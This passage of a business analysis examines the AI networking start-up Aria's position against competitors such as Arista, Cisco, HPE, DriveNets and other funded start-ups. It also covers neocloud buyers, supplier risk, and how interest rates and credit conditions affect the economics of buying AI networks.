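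Cisco designs its own switch chips and offers them with either its own operating system or SONiC. According to a post by Ben Story linked by Bits in Flight, Cisco has become the third-largest contributor to SONiC, after Microsoft and Nvidia. An open operating system such as SONiC therefore no longer sets a start-up apart from the established companies.

Cisco is after the same customers. Its website offers a white paper by theCUBE Research (2026) about neoclouds and sovereign clouds (clouds that serve a particular country). In terms similar to Aria's pitch, the paper calls for networks that can grow from dozens of GPUs to thousands without losing packets, and that let operators see what is happening inside them.

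HPE's networking chief, Rami Rahim, who used to run Juniper, makes almost the same economic argument as Karam. He told analysts that a customer can spend billions on GPUs, but "those resources are not fully utilized" if the network can't keep up. Karam is also competing with a later version of his own product, HPE's Apstra application, which tunes congestion settings automatically.

Supermicro both praises Aria and competes with it. Supermicro's sales rose 298% to $19.95 billion in the three months to September, Wheatley reports, and its chief executive describes the company as a supplier of complete data centers. A neocloud that buys Supermicro servers can add Supermicro's 64-port 800G switches to the same order, though these come without Aria's telemetry or agents.

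Other companies can fill part of that gap. Peter Welcher describes Aviz Networks as "Red Hat but for SONiC", a reference to the company that sells support for Linux. He also covers Netris, which automates the setup of very large AI data centers. An operator could combine one company's switches with software from Aviz and Netris, but its own engineers would have to make them work together.

DriveNets handles collisions differently. Its first switch cuts packets into small cells and spreads them evenly over all the links, and the last switch puts them back together. The first switch also waits for permission from the receiving side before it sends, so when many accelerators send to one, the data waits at the edge of the network instead of blocking other traffic. This leaves much less for software to tune. The method requires a different family of Broadcom chips, with larger buffers, so Aria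 can't add it to its current switches through an update.

DriveNets has an interest in describing its 2,560-GPU deployment at Bentaus favorably, but a prospective buyer can ask Bentaus how the network has performed. At the calculator's price, Aria would receive about $16.6 million in revenue from a network of that size. Aria would need eight such sales a year to equal 1% of Arista's revenue for 2026.

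### What is left for Aria?

Most items on Aria's list of features have a close equivalent elsewhere.

| What Aria offers | Who offers something similar |
|---|---|
| Switches with Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 | Arista |
| A supported version of SONiC | Supermicro, Dell, Cisco, Aviz |
| Network data matched with jobs | Arista |
| Counters from switches and NICs together | Nvidia |
| Questions in ordinary language | Arista |
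| Automatic congestion tuning | HPE |
| Freedom to change accelerators | Any maker of standard Ethernet switches |

Load balancing is also hard to sell as unique. Tony Mattke, another attendee at Arista's presentation, recalls thinking that the company's slide on the subject "could have any vendor's logo on it". He made an exception for Arista's operating system, which the company has developed for two decades. Aria has no direct equivalent.

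Aria's own contribution is mainly the code it runs inside the switch chip, along with weekly updates and the engineers who come with the product. Arista could write similar code but has less reason to hurry, because its sales are already growing by more than 50% a year and changing software that more than 100 AI customers depend on is risky. Aria can change its product faster while it has few customers, but it will lose some of that freedom as it gains more.

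Aria's engineers may be harder for a large company to match. Arista or Cisco could send specialists to a few important customers, but a neocloud with 1,000 accelerators is a small account for either. Its $6.5 million order would be significant for Aria, so it can expect attention from senior people, though this advantage will also shrink if Aria succeeds.

### Other start-ups raised more

Aria's $125 million is a large first round, but at least two other AI networking start-ups have raised more.

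| Company | Amount | Date | Layer | Direct rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aria | $125 million | April 2026 | Switch systems and software | – |
| Eridu | More than $200 million | March 2026 | New switch hardware | Later, if it sells to neoclouds |
| Upscale AI | $200 million, after a $100 million seed round | January 2026 | Chips for scale-up networks | No, and a possible supplier |

Intel Capital, an investor in Upscale AI, says the company's backers value it at more than $1 billion. The managing partner of Premji Invest, another backer, cites the team's experience designing and deploying this kind of chip. Designing an advanced chip takes years and costs a great deal before the first sale, so a chip company needs more money than one that buys its chips from Broadcom. The larger sum doesn't mean investors think Upscale AI has a better product.

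If Upscale AI or another newcomer produces a competitive switch chip, Aria could adapt its telemetry code and use that chip instead of Broadcom's, or at least negotiate better prices with Broadcom.

Eridu may become a more direct competitor. Narcisi reports that Eridu's first customers are hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run the largest data centers). It plans to sell to neoclouds and large businesses later, through sales partners, which would bring it into Aria's market.

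Nexthop, also on Narcisi's list, has products more like Aria's because it sells complete switches, but it designs them mainly for hyperscalers. Several other start-ups work on different layers. Xsight Labs designs switch chips, Cornelis Networks sells its own NICs and switches for a network that competes with InfiniBand, and Salience Labs develops optical switches. Lumilens, which announced its plans in August 2026, makes optical links and puts optics next to the chip to replace plug-in transceivers. A cluster could use both Lumilens' optics and Aria's software.

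Other well-funded start-ups affect Aria even where they don't compete with it for customers, because they recruit from the same few companies and need many of the same components. An investor who has already backed one AI networking company may also hesitate to back another.

### Why neoclouds are the likely buyers

Hyperscalers can already do much of what Aria sells. Microsoft created SONiC and helped develop the MRC protocol, while Google builds its own networks for its TPUs. These companies buy enough switches to negotiate directly with chip makers, and a team of 50 network engineers is a small expense for them.

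Story argues that midsized companies usually need only the front-end network, since they don't train large models across many racks. Aria has less to offer them because the problems its software addresses arise mostly in scale-out networks.

Neoclouds fall between these two groups. They run clusters with thousands of accelerators, but a young one may have only a handful of network specialists. If five engineers at $400,000 a year each could tune a cluster of 1,000 accelerators as well as Aria can, they would cost $2 million a year, more than the $1.47 million that one point of MFU brings in. For a cluster of 100,000, the same team would cost about 1% of the gain from one point. Small operators therefore have a much stronger reason to buy this skill from a supplier that can share it among many customers.

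This group of buyers is large. Nvidia's finance chief said in August that about half of its data center business came from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). If that share held the following quarter, those customers spent about $54 billion with Nvidia in those three months. They aren't all neoclouds, and since they already buy from Nvidia, many probably buy its networking equipment too.

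Neoclouds also want to start earning quickly. On EPS Global's podcast, Matt Free of Aria said the priorities for anyone building an AI data center are speed and lower risk. At Aria's figure of $7.20 an hour per accelerator, a 1,000-accelerator cluster that opens four weeks late loses about $4.8 million in revenue. That is more than a three-point MFU gain would bring in over a year, so a supplier that delivers on time can be worth more than one with a slightly better network.

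This may not favor Aria. Power, optics and supply chains are the main obstacles for neoclouds over the next 12 to 18 months, according to the podcast. Arista says it spent six months improving its supply and has signed multiyear agreements with important component makers, according to Cooney. Aria could win orders from customers who are tired of waiting for a larger supplier, but only if it can get scarce parts that the larger supplier can't.

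### Would they trust a newcomer?

Operators have good reason to hesitate before buying vital equipment from a start-up. If the network fails completely, every accelerator that depends on it stops doing useful work. In a cluster of 10,000 accelerators at $7.20 an hour each, one lost day costs $1.7 million. Raising MFU by one point from 43% is worth about $40,000 a day, so a one-day outage cancels 43 days of that gain.

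A customer that plans to use its network for five years also needs the supplier to survive until 2031 or later to provide security fixes and spare parts. Aria hasn't published its costs, but if it spent $5 million a month from April 2026 and had no sales, $125 million would last 25 months, until May 2028. Growth can use up cash as well. A network for 10,000 accelerators would sell for about $65 million, and if the parts cost half of that, Aria might have to pay more than $30 million for them before the customer paid.

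Established suppliers can make longer support commitments. Story points to Nokia's four-year commitment for its tested network designs. The same commitment from Aria would be worth less, because customers couldn't enforce it if Aria closed.

One of Aria's replies is that it uses open standards. If Aria failed, the cables, transceivers and NICs would still work with another company's Ethernet switches. Aria's switches would also keep forwarding packets, perhaps with SONiC support from a company like Aviz. Open standards would therefore keep the operator from losing its whole investment, though they don't make Aria less likely to fail.

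Aria also responds by embedding engineers with its customers, and says in its release that the system "is not a black box". The engineers can find faults that a telephone support line would miss, and the customer's staff can learn from them. But a customer that leaves all the difficult work to these engineers becomes more dependent on Aria and would be worse off if they left.

A buyer could reduce the risk further by starting with one small cluster, keeping spare switches on site, and securing the right to use Aria's source code if the company closes. It could also buy through a systems integrator that takes responsibility for the whole cluster, as some of Aria's customers already do. The integrator would then have to judge whether Aria is reliable, and might ask Aria for a lower price in return for taking on the risk.

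Eridu's choice of first customers suggests that large operators may not always avoid newcomers. Hyperscalers can test unfamiliar equipment thoroughly, use it in one part of a data center and survive if the supplier fails. A neocloud with a single cluster can do much less of this. The buyers who need Aria's help most may therefore be the least able to risk buying from it.

### Falling shares and borrowed money

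Arista's shares rose more than 9% after it announced its results on 3 November 2026, but two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% as investors worried about the cost and financing of AI. At the end of the month, the Bank of England warned that heavy borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. Sales of AI equipment were still growing fast in the latest results, so the market fall and the Bank's warning reflected worry about the future more than a drop in current demand.

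Neoclouds are exposed to such worries because many borrow to buy accelerators and repay the loans from rental income. If a neocloud borrowed the full $100 million cost of a cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each additional percentage point of interest would cost it about $1 million in the first year, or two-thirds of what one point of MFU earns. It would need a gain of about two MFU points to offset a three-point rise in its interest rate.

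Interest also makes the network itself more expensive. If the neocloud borrows the $6.5 million for the network and repays it in five equal yearly installments, it pays $1.63 million a year at an interest rate of 8% and $1.80 million at 12%. To cover this, it needs an MFU gain of 1.1 points at 8% and 1.2 at 12%, compared with 0.9 without interest. So higher rates alone wouldn't eliminate the financial case for Aria, as long as the neocloud could still sell its tokens at the assumed price.

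A shortage of credit would do more harm, because neoclouds would postpone new clusters, where Aria's financial case is strongest. Operators would then try to get more from their existing clusters, which fits Aria's message, but they would struggle to afford replacing a working network. Aria might do better if it sold its software for switches that customers already own, though it would first have to make the software work on them.

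Lenders may also influence the choice of supplier. When equipment secures a loan, the lender wants to be able to sell it if the borrower can't pay. Used Nvidia or Arista switches have many potential buyers, while used Aria switches would probably have very few. On a $100 million cluster the difference in resale value is minor, because most of the value is in the accelerators, but a nervous lender could still insist on a well-known supplier.

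Aria would face the same nervous investors if it needed another round. It raised its money in April, before the autumn decline, which gives it some time. A start-up that has to raise money in a weak market usually gives up a larger share of the company for the same sum, and potential customers may delay orders until they know it has raised the money.
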